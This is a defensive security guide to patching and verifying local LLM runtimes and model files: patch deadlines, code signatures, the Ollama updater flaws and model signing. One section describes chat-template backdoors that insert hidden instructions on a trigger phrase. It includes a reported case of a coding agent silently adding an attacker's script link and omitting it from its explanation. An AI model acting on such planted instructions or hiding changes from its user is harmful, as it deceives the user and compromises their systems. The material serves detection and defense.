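The median time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack has fallen from 840 days in 2018 to under two days, according to figures reported in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026). The figures come from Checkmarx, which sells security testing. A median like this normally counts only flaws that attackers did use, and most flaws never appear in a known attack, so a given runtime flaw won't necessarily be attacked within two days. But a monthly patch cycle is too slow for the flaws that attackers do use.

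Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to fully fix them rose from 32 to 43 days. About 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time.

AI will probably shorten the time further. By May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a test attack chain that no earlier model had completed, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Finding the flaw behind a patch is easier when the code is public, as it is for Ollama, llama.cpp and vLLM. An attacker can give a model the code from before and after an update and ask what the change prevents. A quiet fix such as Ollama's in February therefore gives less protection than it once did.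 *Bleeding Llama*, a later article with the same title as Cyera's, describes people publishing exploit code for that flaw while hardly anyone was working on detection.

The same tools help maintainers find flaws first, which improves security but means more updates to install. Administrators need a way to decide which updates can wait.

### What the US directive requires

Binding Operational Directive 26-04 is an order from CISA to US federal civilian agencies. CISA issued it on June 10, 2026, and its deadlines apply from December 7. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets each deadline with four questions:

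- Can people reach the machine from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give total or only partial control of the machine?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three for every CVE, so an agency only has to answer the first. The table condenses the 16 combinations in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (Netzer, 2026).

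| Machine and flaw | Automated, total control | Automated, partial control | Not automated, total control | Not automated, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the internet, in KEV | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders | 14 days |
| On the internet, not in KEV | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Internal, in KEV | 3 days and a check for intruders | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
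| Internal, not in KEV | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes the strictest tier more broadly, as covering every KEV flaw that gives total control. That would cut one of the 14-day entries to three days, so an agency should check that case against the directive itself.

The short deadlines apply to few flaws. In CISA's trial at one large agency, about 1% of cases had to be fixed within three days, and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that a remotely exploitable flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database got a three-day deadline in August. A flaw that only someone already on the machine could exploit got two weeks. Taking a machine off the internet also lengthens its deadline, so closing port 11434 gives an owner more time to patch.

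Cybersecurity Dive points out that a vendor can need more than three days to write a patch, in which case the agency would have to disconnect the system. Owners of exposed LMCache servers were in that position in October.

### Deadlines for the 400 machines

The directive doesn't bind private organizations, though CISA (2026) offers it to them as a practical tool. It would be too lenient for the 10 shared servers if copied unchanged. Because they are internal, patching a flaw like CVE-2026-137567 could wait 60 days, even though one infected machine inside the firewall might be enough to exploit it. The directive also identifies flaws by their CVE, so it wouldn't have covered Bleeding Llama during the two months when that flaw had none.

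The organization therefore proposes its own shorter deadlines, which are not a standard. Each deadline is counted from the release of the fix or the first public account of the flaw, whichever comes first.

| Situation | Temporary protection | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is reachable from the internet, or attackers are using the flaw | Same day | 3 days, with a check for intruders |
| Shared server, and the attack works over the network | 1 day | 7 days |
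| Laptop or workstation on loopback, and the attack needs a malicious file or a program on the machine | No new model files until the patch is in | 14 days |
| Any other update to the runtime, driver, toolkit or packages | None | 30 days |

Temporary protection can mean closing a port, turning off a feature or stopping the program. If no patch exists by the deadline, the protection stays in place.

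### Fast updates, testing and pinned versions

An update can break a working setup. A new runtime version may handle a chat template differently, and a new version of PyTorch, the library vLLM runs on, may need a newer graphics driver. Updates can also introduce security flaws. A team that stayed on llama.cpp build b7400 would have avoided both the sleep flaws, which entered in December 2025 with b7492, and the RPC flaw of November 2026, which entered with b11450.

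Build b7400 has the RPC flaw that b8492 fixed and the llama-server flaw that b12604 fixed. An old version's flaws are also easier to exploit because public records describe them. Staying on an old build permanently is the worst choice for any program that takes requests from other people.

llama.cpp builds come out too often for anyone to test them all. The build number rose by 54 in the three days before b12658. A workable compromise is for an organization to test one build, install only that build and replace it within 30 days. For vLLM, the organization can pin the whole Python environment in a container image and rebuild the image for each update, since changing one package at a time can leave a combination that nobody has tested.

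Routine updates can wait a week before testing starts, which gives the public time to notice a faulty or tampered release. Urgent fixes go straight to a shorter test. On Windows, the organization installs Ollama with its own device-management tool because Ollama's updater failed to check signatures.

### A seven-day rollout

Suppose Ollama announces a flaw like CVE-2026-7482 on a Monday and releases a fixed version the same day. The inventory shows Ollama on 290 of the 400 machines: 220 laptops, 62 workstations and 8 shared servers. The organization has seven days to patch the servers and tries to meet the same deadline on the other machines.

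| Day | Work | Machines updated so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm that the proxies refuse create and push requests; update a test group of 10 laptops, 5 workstations and 1 server | 16 |
| 2 | Update the other 7 servers, one or two at a time | 23 |
| 3 | Update the other 57 workstations and the first 50 laptops | 130 |
| 4 | Update the other 160 laptops | 290 |
| 5 to 7 | Find machines that failed, missed the update or did not restart | |

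The proxies already limit users to chat requests and the model list, so the servers have temporary protection within an hour. This allows time for a day of testing. The test group loads each approved model, sends it 20 fixed prompts, and checks that the answers make sense, that the model is running on the GPU and that the coding tools still connect. If two of the 16 machines fail in the same way, the rollout stops. Going back to the old version is an option only while the temporary protection holds.

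The 290 figure for day 4 is the plan, and the actual number may differ because some laptops will be in drawers, on planes or with people on leave. A machine that reconnects after the deadline should get the update before it can use the network for anything else.

The other 110 machines also need checking. Ollama's fix doesn't correct flaws in llama.cpp, and a llama.cpp flaw would require a list that includes LM Studio, Jan and every copy that a developer compiled. Those developers have to rebuild their own copies, so they should get the minimum build number and the deadline on day 1.

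### Checking the version in use

A program keeps running its old code until it restarts. Even Ollama's automatic updates take effect only after the user restarts it. On Linux, an administrator can replace the driver's files while the old driver stays in memory. The audit therefore has to read the version from the running program.

| Component | Installed version | Version in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Software list or file properties | `curl http://127.0.0.1:11434/api/version` |
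| llama-server | `llama-server --version` | The `build_info` value at `/props` |
| vLLM | `pip show vllm` in its own environment | The reply at `/version` |
| NVIDIA driver on Linux | `modinfo -F version nvidia` | `cat /proc/driver/nvidia/version` |
| Linux kernel | Package list | `uname -r` |
| Container | ID of the image on disk | Image ID in `docker inspect` for the running container |

The last row checks for the common mistake of running `docker pull` without recreating the container. The command downloads a new image, but a running container keeps using the old one.

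In the example, the device-management tool shows on day 7 that 281 of the 290 machines have the new version installed. A script that checks the running copies finds the new version on only 268. The other 13 are still vulnerable and need a restart, although a report based on installed software would have listed them as fixed. The 9 machines that didn't report count as unpatched.

The script has to compare versions as numbers. In alphabetical order, 0.9.0 comes after 0.17.1 and b9445 comes after b12658, so a text comparison would pass both old versions. A self-compiled llama.cpp can report build 0 or 1 if the developer downloaded the source without its full history. The script should fail such a copy until someone has checked which source commit it was built from. The script should also query every model server in the inventory, since a second copy of Ollama in a container may be older than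 the one on port 11434.

To test the script, the administrator keeps one isolated machine on an old version. A second machine has the new version installed but is still running the old one. The script should fail both machines.

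## Verifying that a runtime is signed

A counterfeit program can report the right version, because whoever builds a program chooses its version number. A code signature lets an administrator check who published a file before anyone runs it.

### From build to launch

For a Windows installer such as OllamaSetup.exe, signing and checking follow this order:

1. The publisher signs the installer's hash and attaches the signature, along with a certificate that ties the public key to the publisher's name.
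2. An independent timestamp server signs a statement of when the signature existed.
3. The user's computer checks the signature against the file.
4. The computer follows the certificate chain. A certificate authority (CA), a company that verifies publishers' identities, signed the publisher's certificate, and the chain must end at a root certificate that the operating system already trusts.
5. The computer may also check whether the CA has revoked the certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires.

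A timestamp lets the computer check whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. Without one, the signature stops being valid when the certificate expires. Timestamps matter more now that industry rules limit new code-signing certificates to 460 days. The Eclectic Light Company, a website about Macs, noted in January 2026 that a developer's installer from April 2017 was still valid, while the certificate on a macOS installer that Apple signed in December 2019 had expired. An expired certificate is a reason to download a newer copy, but it doesn't prove tampering.

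Revocation is less reliable than the other checks. Operating systems often accept a file if they can't reach the CA, so an offline laptop may run a program whose certificate the CA revoked last week. Signatures timestamped before the revocation date also normally stay valid, so if the CA chooses a date after a thief began using the key, files the thief signed before that date still pass.

### What a valid signature proves

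A valid signature shows that a file was signed with a particular key and has not been changed since, but the administrator still has to check the signer's name, because any registered company can buy a certificate. The software company Omada makes this a separate step in its customer instructions, *Release package signing*. One check confirms that the certificate leads to a trusted root, and another confirms that it belongs to Omada and matches a fingerprint published for that release.

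A named signer can also be dishonest. Rogue Authority's *The captcha that can’t be passed* (2026) describes a malicious installer signed with an Extended Validation certificate, a type that requires stricter identity checks. The certificate authority issued it on September 16, 2026, and the attackers signed the installer on October 2. While the user tried to solve a fake captcha, the installer added a second program that ran every ten minutes and could download and start others. The second program had a valid signature from an unrelated signer.

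Attackers can also steal a key. In 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ leaked two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates with their keys, and other criminals soon used them to sign malware. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because of an exception for old drivers. Since June 2023, industry rules have required publishers to keep new signing keys in secure hardware. The hardware makes a key hard to copy, but an intruder on the build server may still be able to use it to sign a file.

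A signed program can still have flaws. For example, a genuine copy of Ollama 0.17.0 is vulnerable to the memory leak CVE-2026-7482. An attacker who can't forge a signature may offer an old, genuine version instead, so an updater should also refuse any version older than the installed one.

### How the platforms differ

| Method | What the signature covers | Who vouches for the signer | Main gap |
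|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Authenticode | A program or installer | A commercial CA | Windows can run unsigned programs |
| Apple Developer ID and notarization | An app, installer or disk image | Apple | Apple's malware scan can miss things |
| Linux packages | The repository's index or each package | The owner of a key the machine trusts | Programs installed without the package manager |
| Container signature | The hash of an image | The owner of a key or login account | Docker does not require one by default |
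| Build attestation | A statement of how a file was built | The build service | Someone usually has to run the check |

On Windows, an administrator who finds that an installer is unsigned should wait for a signed copy. The missing signature may be the publisher's mistake, but a counterfeit could look the same. Foundry, which makes graphics software, once released an unsigned installer. According to Foundry's *ID 564662*, Microsoft's SmartScreen filter blocked it instead of showing Foundry as the verified publisher.

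On a Mac, Gatekeeper checks apps from outside the App Store for a Developer ID certificate, according to Apple Developer Forums' *Gatekeeper*. Apple issues these certificates. For notarization, the developer also uploads the app to Apple, which scans it for malware and issues a ticket that the developer can attach to the app. Jorvik Software's *My Sincere Apologies* (2026) describes how a small developer signed apps with a certificate meant for testing. Customers saw a warning that Apple could not verify that the apps were free of malware, although they were harmless.

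Linux distributions usually sign packages with their own keys. With apt, the package manager on Debian and Ubuntu, the signature covers an index that leads to the hash of every package. If someone copies a package file from a colleague and installs it directly, apt does not check it against that index. RPM packages, used by Red Hat and Fedora, can each carry a signature. If the distribution built its own package of a runtime, the signature identifies the distribution, not the runtime's developers.

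Container images have a tag, such as "latest", and a hash. The publisher can move the tag to a different image at any time, so a signature check should name the image by its hash. Cosign, part of the open-source project Sigstore, is a common signing tool. With Sigstore, a developer or an automated build job can log in with an existing account and receive a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but someone who takes over the account can still sign. Signatures go into a public log.

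A build attestation is a signed statement that links a file's hash to the source code and the build job that produced it. GitHub creates attestations with Sigstore for projects that turn them on. Checking attestations can expose a file that someone built elsewhere and uploaded to the project's release page, but not malicious code that someone added to the project before the official build, because the attestation would still be accurate.

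### Why a checksum on the download page is weaker

A checksum, or published hash, catches a damaged download but gives little protection from an attacker who can change the download page.

An attack of this kind hit OVHcloud, a French cloud company, on October 19, 2026. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) describes how an attacker used a contributor's GitHub account to replace the downloads of five existing releases of OVHcloud's command-line tool with files that stole passwords and keys. The replacement files stayed up for as long as 94 minutes. The attacker did not change the source code or the official build system. A checksum made from the replacement files would have matched them, but an attestation check would have failed because the official build system had not produced them.

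A hash is more useful when someone recorded it earlier and keeps it elsewhere. For example, ORNL, a US national laboratory, hosts a copy of a Linux package recipe for Ollama, which contains the expected hash of Ollama's source code. The build stops if someone later swaps the source, but not if the source was already malicious when the packager recorded the hash.

An encrypted connection to a website doesn't replace a signature. Sherief, a software developer, points out that encryption can protect an install script on its way to the machine, but the script can then install unsigned programs that nobody can check later. Installing a runtime by piping a web script into the Linux command line has this weakness.

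### Checking a file on each operating system

On Windows, PowerShell shows the signature and the signer:

`Get-AuthenticodeSignature .\OllamaSetup.exe | Format-List Status, SignerCertificate, TimeStamperCertificate`

The status should be "Valid" and the signer's organization should be exactly "Ollama Inc.", the name that Ollama's own updater now requires. Microsoft's SignTool, which comes with the Windows developer kit, also checks for revocation:

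`signtool verify /pa /v .\OllamaSetup.exe`

On a Mac, three commands check whether the app is intact, who signed it and whether Gatekeeper accepts it:

`codesign --verify --deep --strict --verbose=2 /Applications/Ollama.app`

`codesign -dv --verbose=4 /Applications/Ollama.app`

`spctl -a -vv -t exec /Applications/Ollama.app`

The second should show the team identifier 3MU9H2V9Y9, which App Catalog's *Ollama* lists for the developer. App Catalog is a third party, so the administrator should check this value against a fresh copy from Ollama's website before adding it to the baseline. The third should print "accepted" and "source=Notarized Developer ID", which Gnomad's *macOS Notarization* gives as the result for a notarized build.

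The first command alone is not enough. A user on the Apple Developer Forums ran a similar check on a command-line tool, and the tool passed even though it had no team identifier. It had an ad-hoc signature, which protects a program against changes but contains no certificate and can be made by anyone.

On Linux, the method depends on how the runtime is distributed. For an RPM package, `rpm -K FILE.rpm` should print "digests signatures OK". If it prints only "digests OK", the package is intact but has no signature. For apt, `apt-get update` should finish without a signature error, and the repository's entry must not contain `trusted=yes`, which turns the check off. For an archive, `sha256sum FILE` prints the hash, which the administrator compares with a separately stored record.

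For a file with a GitHub attestation, the command is:

`gh attestation verify FILE --repo OWNER/PROJECT`

The administrator must specify the official project. With cosign, the administrator likewise specifies the expected account and login service, because a valid signature from anyone else does not show that the runtime is genuine.

| System | Results that should stop the installation |
|---|---|
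| Windows | "NotSigned", "HashMismatch", "NotTrusted", "UnknownError", or a different organization |
| macOS | "rejected", "not signed at all", a missing or different team identifier, or any error about changed files |
| Linux packages | "NOT OK", "NOKEY", "NO_PUBKEY", "BADSIG", or no signature where the baseline requires one |
| Linux archives | A hash that differs from the stored one |
| Containers and attestations | No match for the expected account or project |

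If the signature check fails, the administrator should download the file again from the official source on a different network. Omada notes that an outdated list of root certificates can also break the certificate chain, so the administrator should update the operating system before assuming an attack. If the second copy also fails, the administrator should tell the publisher. Clicking "Open Anyway" on a Mac dismisses the warning but doesn't fix the signature problem.

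### Which runtimes sign their releases

There is good public evidence that Ollama's desktop versions are signed, but much less for the other runtimes. "Unconfirmed" in the table means that the administrator has to test the current file, which may still be signed.

| Runtime | Status in December 2026 | Check before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama for Windows | Signed; the updater requires "Ollama Inc." | Authenticode status and signer |
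| Ollama for macOS | Signed with an Apple Developer ID | Team identifier and notarization |
| Ollama for Linux | Checksums with past releases; signature or attestation unconfirmed | Hash stored separately |
| LM Studio | Unconfirmed | Signature naming its maker, Element Labs |
| llama.cpp | Unconfirmed for ready-made downloads | GitHub attestation for ggml-org/llama.cpp |
| vLLM | Unconfirmed | Attestation on the package's PyPI page; container signature |

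For Linux, a mirror of Ollama's July 2025 release on SourceForge (2025) contains a file named sha256sum.txt. vLLM is distributed through PyPI, the main Python package site, which can display an attestation for each file, but the installer pip does not check it by default. An organization can at least list the approved hashes and install with `pip install --require-hashes`, which rejects any package file whose hash is not listed.

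A copy of llama.cpp that a developer compiles has no publisher's signature. The organization can record the source commit and sign the compiled program with its own key. It can later use that signature in an allow-list that controls which programs may start.

### The Ollama updater on Windows

Ollama's Windows updater downloads updates without checking who signed them. Ollama's tray application, the small program behind the icon near the clock, starts at login, looks for a new version and downloads the installer into a folder for pending updates. It can run that installer at a later login.

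CVE-2026-42248 made the verification function on Windows approve every download. CVE-2026-42249 let a hostile server place a program in the Startup folder, because the updater built part of the folder path from a header in the server's reply and didn't check that the path stayed inside the update folder.

Each flaw made the other worse. According to Help Net Security, the updater would normally have deleted a file that failed verification, but every file passed. The planted program also lacked the mark that Windows puts on files from the internet, so the user got no warning. Setting Ollama to listen only on loopback did not help, because Ollama itself connected to the update server.

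Sources disagree about how hard the attack was. Hartmann (2026), in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week*, says control of a hotel's Wi-Fi or DNS would be enough. Bartłomiej Dmitruk of Striga told Help Net Security that an attacker on the network would also need a forged certificate. Dmitruk's account is more convincing. An attacker who controls the hotel's network can redirect a laptop to the wrong server, but that server normally won't have a valid certificate for Ollama's domain.

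The risk is higher in organizations that inspect encrypted traffic, because they install their own root certificate on every laptop. An intruder who controls the inspection system could forge the update server's certificate. Someone with access to a laptop could instead change the update address. The attack required automatic downloads, which were on by default.

CERT Polska scored both flaws 7.7 out of 10. On the day of publication, CISA recorded no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack, according to MITRE's *Missing Signature Verification for Updates in Ollama* (2026).

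Ollama's updater did check signatures on macOS. Ollama 0.14.1 fixed a "macOS auto-update signature verification failure", according to Package Updates, a feed on the forum of the hosting platform Cloudron. This suggests that the Mac check had been rejecting updates, whereas the Windows check accepted everything.

### Disclosure and fix

Striga reported the flaws on January 27, 2026, but got no reply from Ollama's security address. One maintainer acknowledged the report by personal email and then stopped answering. After five weeks, CERT Polska took over coordination. It published both flaws on April 29, when no fix existed.

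Ollama added the fix to its source code on May 11, 104 days after the report. According to Hartmann, the Windows updater now uses Windows to verify the installer's signature and then checks that the signer is exactly "Ollama Inc.", so it rejects an installer validly signed by any other company. It also rejects file names that would put the file in another folder, and it checks the final location before saving.

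A test version with the fix appeared on May 12, according to the app store LazyCat. The first regular release to include it was 0.23.3. Iron Bank, the US Defense Department's collection of container images, has a copy of the release notes in *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*. The copy describes the change only as "harden update flows" and mentions neither CVE.

Every Windows version from 0.12.10 to 0.23.2 is therefore vulnerable, but public records still give a narrower range. CERT Polska's entry in the OSV database, last changed on August 12, ends at 0.17.5, the last version CERT Polska had tested. A scanner that relied on this entry would report no problem on a laptop with version 0.20.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-42249 Detail* has the same tested range and no fixed version. The baseline should set 0.23.3 as the minimum for Windows, although the 30-day rule for routine updates already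 requires a much newer version. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) lists 0.40.17, from November 21, as the latest release.

Updating Ollama closes the hole but does not remove a program that an attacker has already planted. On laptops that ran a vulnerable version, the administrator should look for unexpected programs in the Startup folder and check for a changed update address:

`[Environment]::GetEnvironmentVariable("OLLAMA_UPDATE_URL", "User")`

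The same command with "Machine" in place of "User" checks the setting for the whole computer. Both commands should return nothing. NewMaxx advises treating an unknown program in the Startup folder as a security incident and keeping a copy as evidence before deleting it.

The updater of Time4Popcorn, a version of the streaming program Popcorn Time, had a similar flaw. The Hacker News' *Researchers Push Over 2 Million Updates to Remotely Disable Popcorn Time Updater* (2026) reports that the updater could install unverified code with elevated privileges. In October 2026, the security company Eye Security sent more than 2 million updates to disable it.

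An updater can verify downloads without a commercial certificate. Kadrack, a small music program, includes the developer's public key in every copy and uses it to check updates, according to its *Verify your install*. The developer also publishes the key's fingerprint so that users can confirm they have the right key.

### Automatic updates and the delay of other fixes

Before the fix, Striga advised users to turn off "Auto-download updates" in Ollama's settings. This stopped the updater from fetching anything, so neither flaw could do harm, but it also stopped every other fix from downloading automatically. A user who turned off the setting in April and forgot about it would have missed version 0.23.3, which made the setting safe to turn back on.

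The setting to turn off automatic updates first appeared in Ollama 0.17.1, the same release that fixed the memory leak CVE-2026-7482, so users of 0.17.0 had to install an update before they could use it. Automatic updates were also unreliable. According to the notes for 0.17.4, Ollama would not update itself from 0.17.1, and users had to download the new version by hand.

For a personal laptop, the best solution now is to install a current version of Ollama by hand, check its signature and leave automatic updates on. The owner is more likely to forget a manual update than to be targeted by an attacker who can forge Ollama's certificate.

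An organization can avoid the choice by installing Ollama centrally. In the 400-machine example, 282 laptops and workstations have Ollama. On those that run Windows, the process works like this:

1. An administrator downloads one installer from Ollama and checks the signature, the signer and the version.
2. The administrator records its hash and compares it with another source, such as the entry in WinGet, Microsoft's package manager.
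3. After the tests described in the patching section, the administrator uploads this exact file to the device-management tool.
4. The tool installs it on every machine and reports which installations failed.
5. Ollama's own automatic downloads stay off.

Silent Install HQ's *Ollama* shows that the WinGet entry for version 0.30.2 includes a SHA-256 hash. It also gives the options for installing without questions to the user:

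`OllamaSetup.exe /SP- /VERYSILENT /SUPPRESSMSGBOXES /NORESTART`

A matching hash would show that both downloads are the same file, but not that the original release was safe. Ollama published five numbered releases between October 29 and November 21, so the organization should choose one release to test each month unless an urgent fix appears.

Users can turn automatic downloads back on, so Hartmann suggests a firewall rule that blocks outgoing connections from the tray application, `ollama app.exe`. Local models and command-line downloads still work. The example rule locates the program through `$env:LOCALAPPDATA`, the personal folder of whoever runs the command. If the management tool runs the command under a system account, the rule points to the wrong folder and blocks nothing. The administrator has to use each user's real path and then confirm that the tray application can't connect.

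With central installation, 282 machines can all fall behind on updates if the person responsible goes on leave, so a second person needs to know the process. The device-management tool also becomes a valuable target because it can install software on every machine, so its administrators need phishing-resistant MFA.

### Testing an updater with an altered file

This test uses a genuine installer with one changed byte, so it needs no malware. The administrator first saves a snapshot of a virtual machine that has no real data and no connection to the internet or the office network, then runs the test there.

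The first step is to copy the current installer to `altered.exe` in a test folder and change one byte in the middle:

`$s = [IO.File]::Open("C:\Lab\altered.exe", "Open", "ReadWrite"); $s.Position = [int64]($s.Length / 2); $b = $s.ReadByte(); $s.Position -= 1; $s.WriteByte($b -bxor 1); $s.Close()`

`Get-AuthenticodeSignature C:\Lab\altered.exe` should now return "HashMismatch". If it still returns "Valid", the file is unsuitable for the test, because Authenticode leaves a few parts of a file out of the hash.

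The administrator then installs an older version of Ollama, no earlier than 0.23.3, and uses `OLLAMA_UPDATE_URL` to point it to a test server inside the isolated network. The server offers one file at a time, with an ordinary file name. The administrator restores the snapshot between runs.

| File on the test server | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Genuine, newer Ollama installer | The updater accepts it |
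| The same installer with one changed byte | The updater rejects it |
| A harmless installer with another company's valid signature | The updater rejects it |
| A harmless program without a signature | The updater rejects it |

The administrator has to test the genuine file first. If the updater doesn't accept it, the test server may be set up incorrectly or this version may ignore the changed address, and later rejections wouldn't show that the updater checks signatures. After each rejection, the administrator checks that the file is gone from `%LOCALAPPDATA%\Ollama\updates`, that nothing new is in the Startup folder, and that Ollama still reports its old version after a restart.

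The device-management tool needs the same test, since it now delivers the updates. The administrator offers the altered installer to one isolated test machine under the approved file's name and recorded hash. The tool should refuse to run it. If it installs the file anyway, it probably checked the hash only at upload, and someone who can change files on the tool's server could send any program to the whole fleet.

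## Verifying model files

A signed and fully patched runtime can still do harm, because its signature doesn't cover the model files it opens, which usually come from someone else. A malicious model file can run an attacker's code, trigger a flaw in the runtime or give the model hidden instructions.

### What each file format can do

Pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects, is the most dangerous format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Loading the file runs these instructions, which can call any Python function, including one that starts another program. Older PyTorch models, with names ending in .bin, .pt or .ckpt, usually contain pickles. Recent versions of PyTorch allow only a short list of functions by default, but an application can turn that limit off.

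Hugging Face, the largest site for open-weight models, developed safetensors in 2022. A safetensors file holds only the weights and a description of their layout. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that safetensors became the site's default format in 2023, but that only 6.6% of the models released with weights used it. That count includes many models that hardly anyone downloads, so the share among popular models is probably much higher.

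| File | Contents | Can loading it run code by design? | Baseline rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Yes | Refuse |
| safetensors | Weights | No | Allow, but check the files that come with it |
| GGUF | Weights, tokenizer, settings and chat template | Only the template, which should run in a sandbox | Allow after a check of the template |
| Python files next to the weights | Program code | Yes, if the runtime permits it | Keep vLLM's `--trust-remote-code` off |

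A data-only file can still exploit a bug in the program that reads it. For example, an attacker could trigger the Ollama memory leak CVE-2026-7482 using only a GGUF file that declared more data than it held. llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, ran chat templates without a sandbox, so a template inside a GGUF file could run code on the machine. Version 0.2.72 fixed this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, in 2024.

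### Altered chat templates

A sandbox stops a template from taking over the machine, but the template can still change the text the model receives. GGUF templates use Jinja2, a small language with conditions and loops. Without changing the weights, an attacker can add a condition that checks the user's message for a certain phrase and, when it appears, inserts an instruction in the system prompt's position. If the phrase is absent, the model receives the same text as it did before the template was changed.

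*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* describes backdoors that made models answer most factual questions wrongly. They took fewer than ten lines, in templates that can be hundreds of lines long. In another test, a coding agent built a clean web application until the developer asked it to make the application "production ready". It then added a link to an attacker's script and didn't mention the link in its explanation. Hugging Face's automated scans raised no warning about the poisoned files, because the scans look for malware and unsafe code, and the templates contained neither.

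An administrator can find such a change by comparing the file's template with the one in the original publisher's repository. `gguf-dump --json --no-tensors FILE` prints a GGUF file's metadata, including the template under `tokenizer.chat_template`. For a model already in Ollama, `ollama show --template MODEL` prints the stored template. Some differences are harmless, since many people adapt templates to their own tools. A condition that adds an instruction depending on the user's words is a reason to reject the file.

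The comparison has to be repeated after installation. Researchers attacking NemoClaw changed a template through Ollama's open port long after the download.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A signature on the weights alone would not reveal changes to a template in a separate file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when only the weights are signed, but fails if the publisher signs the whole release and the user checks all of it.

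The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a format for signing whole releases in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its parts, and the process runs as follows:

1. The publisher's tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and tokenizer.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
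3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the signer's certificate or public key in a separate file, often named model.sig. This is a detached signature, so the model files stay as they were.
5. The user's tool checks the signature and confirms that it belongs to the signer the user expects.
6. It hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the results with the manifest.

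The format uses one signature for the whole list because separate signatures would let someone combine files from different releases. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as a weakness of signing each file separately. An attacker could pair new weights with an old configuration, and every signature would still be valid.

### Keyless signing or an organization's own key

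The format works with several kinds of key. Keyless signing, the Sigstore method already described for container images, replaces a permanent key with an account login and a short-lived certificate. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still verify a model after the certificate expires, because the public log keeps a record of the signature.

| | Keyless Sigstore | The organization's own key |
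|---|---|---|
| What the signer has to protect | A login account or an automated build job | A private key, preferably in hardware |
| What the user has to know | The account's name and its login service | The right public key or certificate |
| Public record | Yes, and it shows the signer's identity | None |
| After a theft | The log can reveal signatures the owner did not make | Nobody may notice until a bad model turns up |

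The public log helps only if someone reads it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the guide to the signing tool, tells publishers to monitor the log for entries that use their identity. The tool also supports hardware keys and private Sigstore servers, which suit an organization that doesn't want to publish the names of its internal models.

Keyless signing is better for a publisher with thousands of unknown users, but a hardware key is simpler for the 400-machine organization. The 10 shared servers have no general internet access, and a check against the organization's own public key works offline.

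### Checking a Granite model

IBM signs Granite models with Sigstore and publishes instructions for checking them, though it calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. The administrator first clones the model's repository with Git. Git can leave short text pointers in place of very large files, so IBM has the administrator run `git lfs fetch --all`, `git lfs pull` and `git lfs checkout` to get the real weights, because the hashes would not match without those files.

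The next step installs the tool:

`pip install 'model-signing==v1.1.1'`

IBM's text gives the tool's version as 1.0.1, but its command installs 1.1.1. An attacker could also counterfeit the tool's download, so NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends having pip check the package against a known hash.

The administrator then runs this command in the model's folder:

`model_signing verify sigstore --identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com --identity_provider IBM_LOGIN --signature model.sig --ignore-paths .git --ignore-paths .gitattributes .`

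IBM_LOGIN stands for the address of IBM's login service, `https://sigstore.verify.ibm.com/oauth2`. The identity and the login service matter most in the command because without them the tool could not distinguish IBM's signature from one a stranger made with a free account. The two ignored paths hold Git's own records, which the runtime doesn't load. The dot at the end means the current folder.

The tool should print "Verification succeeded". Red Hat ran a similar check on a Granite model it had signed itself, then deleted config.json and ran the check again, which failed with "Signature mismatch". The table lists that result and the results to expect from other changes.

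| Change to the folder | Expected result |
|---|---|
| None | Success |
| Someone deletes config.json | Failure |
| Someone changes one byte of a signed file | Failure, because the hash no longer matches |
| Someone adds a file | Failure, unless the administrator has told the tool to ignore unsigned files |
| Someone adds a file inside an ignored path | Success, because the tool never looks at it |
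| The administrator enters another signer's identity | Failure |

The `--ignore_unsigned_files` option, listed in Sigstore's *Releases*, is risky. Suppose an attacker adds a file named chat_template.jinja to the folder. Transformers, the library that vLLM uses to read the tokenizer, can load this template instead of the signed one. The check would normally catch the added file, but with the option on, it would succeed and the model would use the attacker's template.

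The baseline should therefore ban that option and list the few paths that administrators may ignore. Newer versions of the tool may also skip some files by default. A change that ralphbean (2025) proposed in December leaves signature files and later statements about the model out of the manifest, so that people can add statements without breaking the original signature. Those files then need their own signatures.

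### Who signs models

NVIDIA has the widest coverage. Since March 2025, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, which marks them with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* gives the example of checking Meta's Llama 3.1 with NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published those files, but not that Meta did.

| Publisher or site | What it signs | Date of the evidence |
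|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NGC catalog | All models that NVIDIA publishes there | Since March 2025 |
| Cohere | All Command models on Hugging Face | October 2025 |
| IBM | Granite models, as an experiment | Undated instructions |
| Google's Kaggle | A prototype that signs models during upload | July 2025 |

Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) is the source for the Command models, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) for Kaggle.

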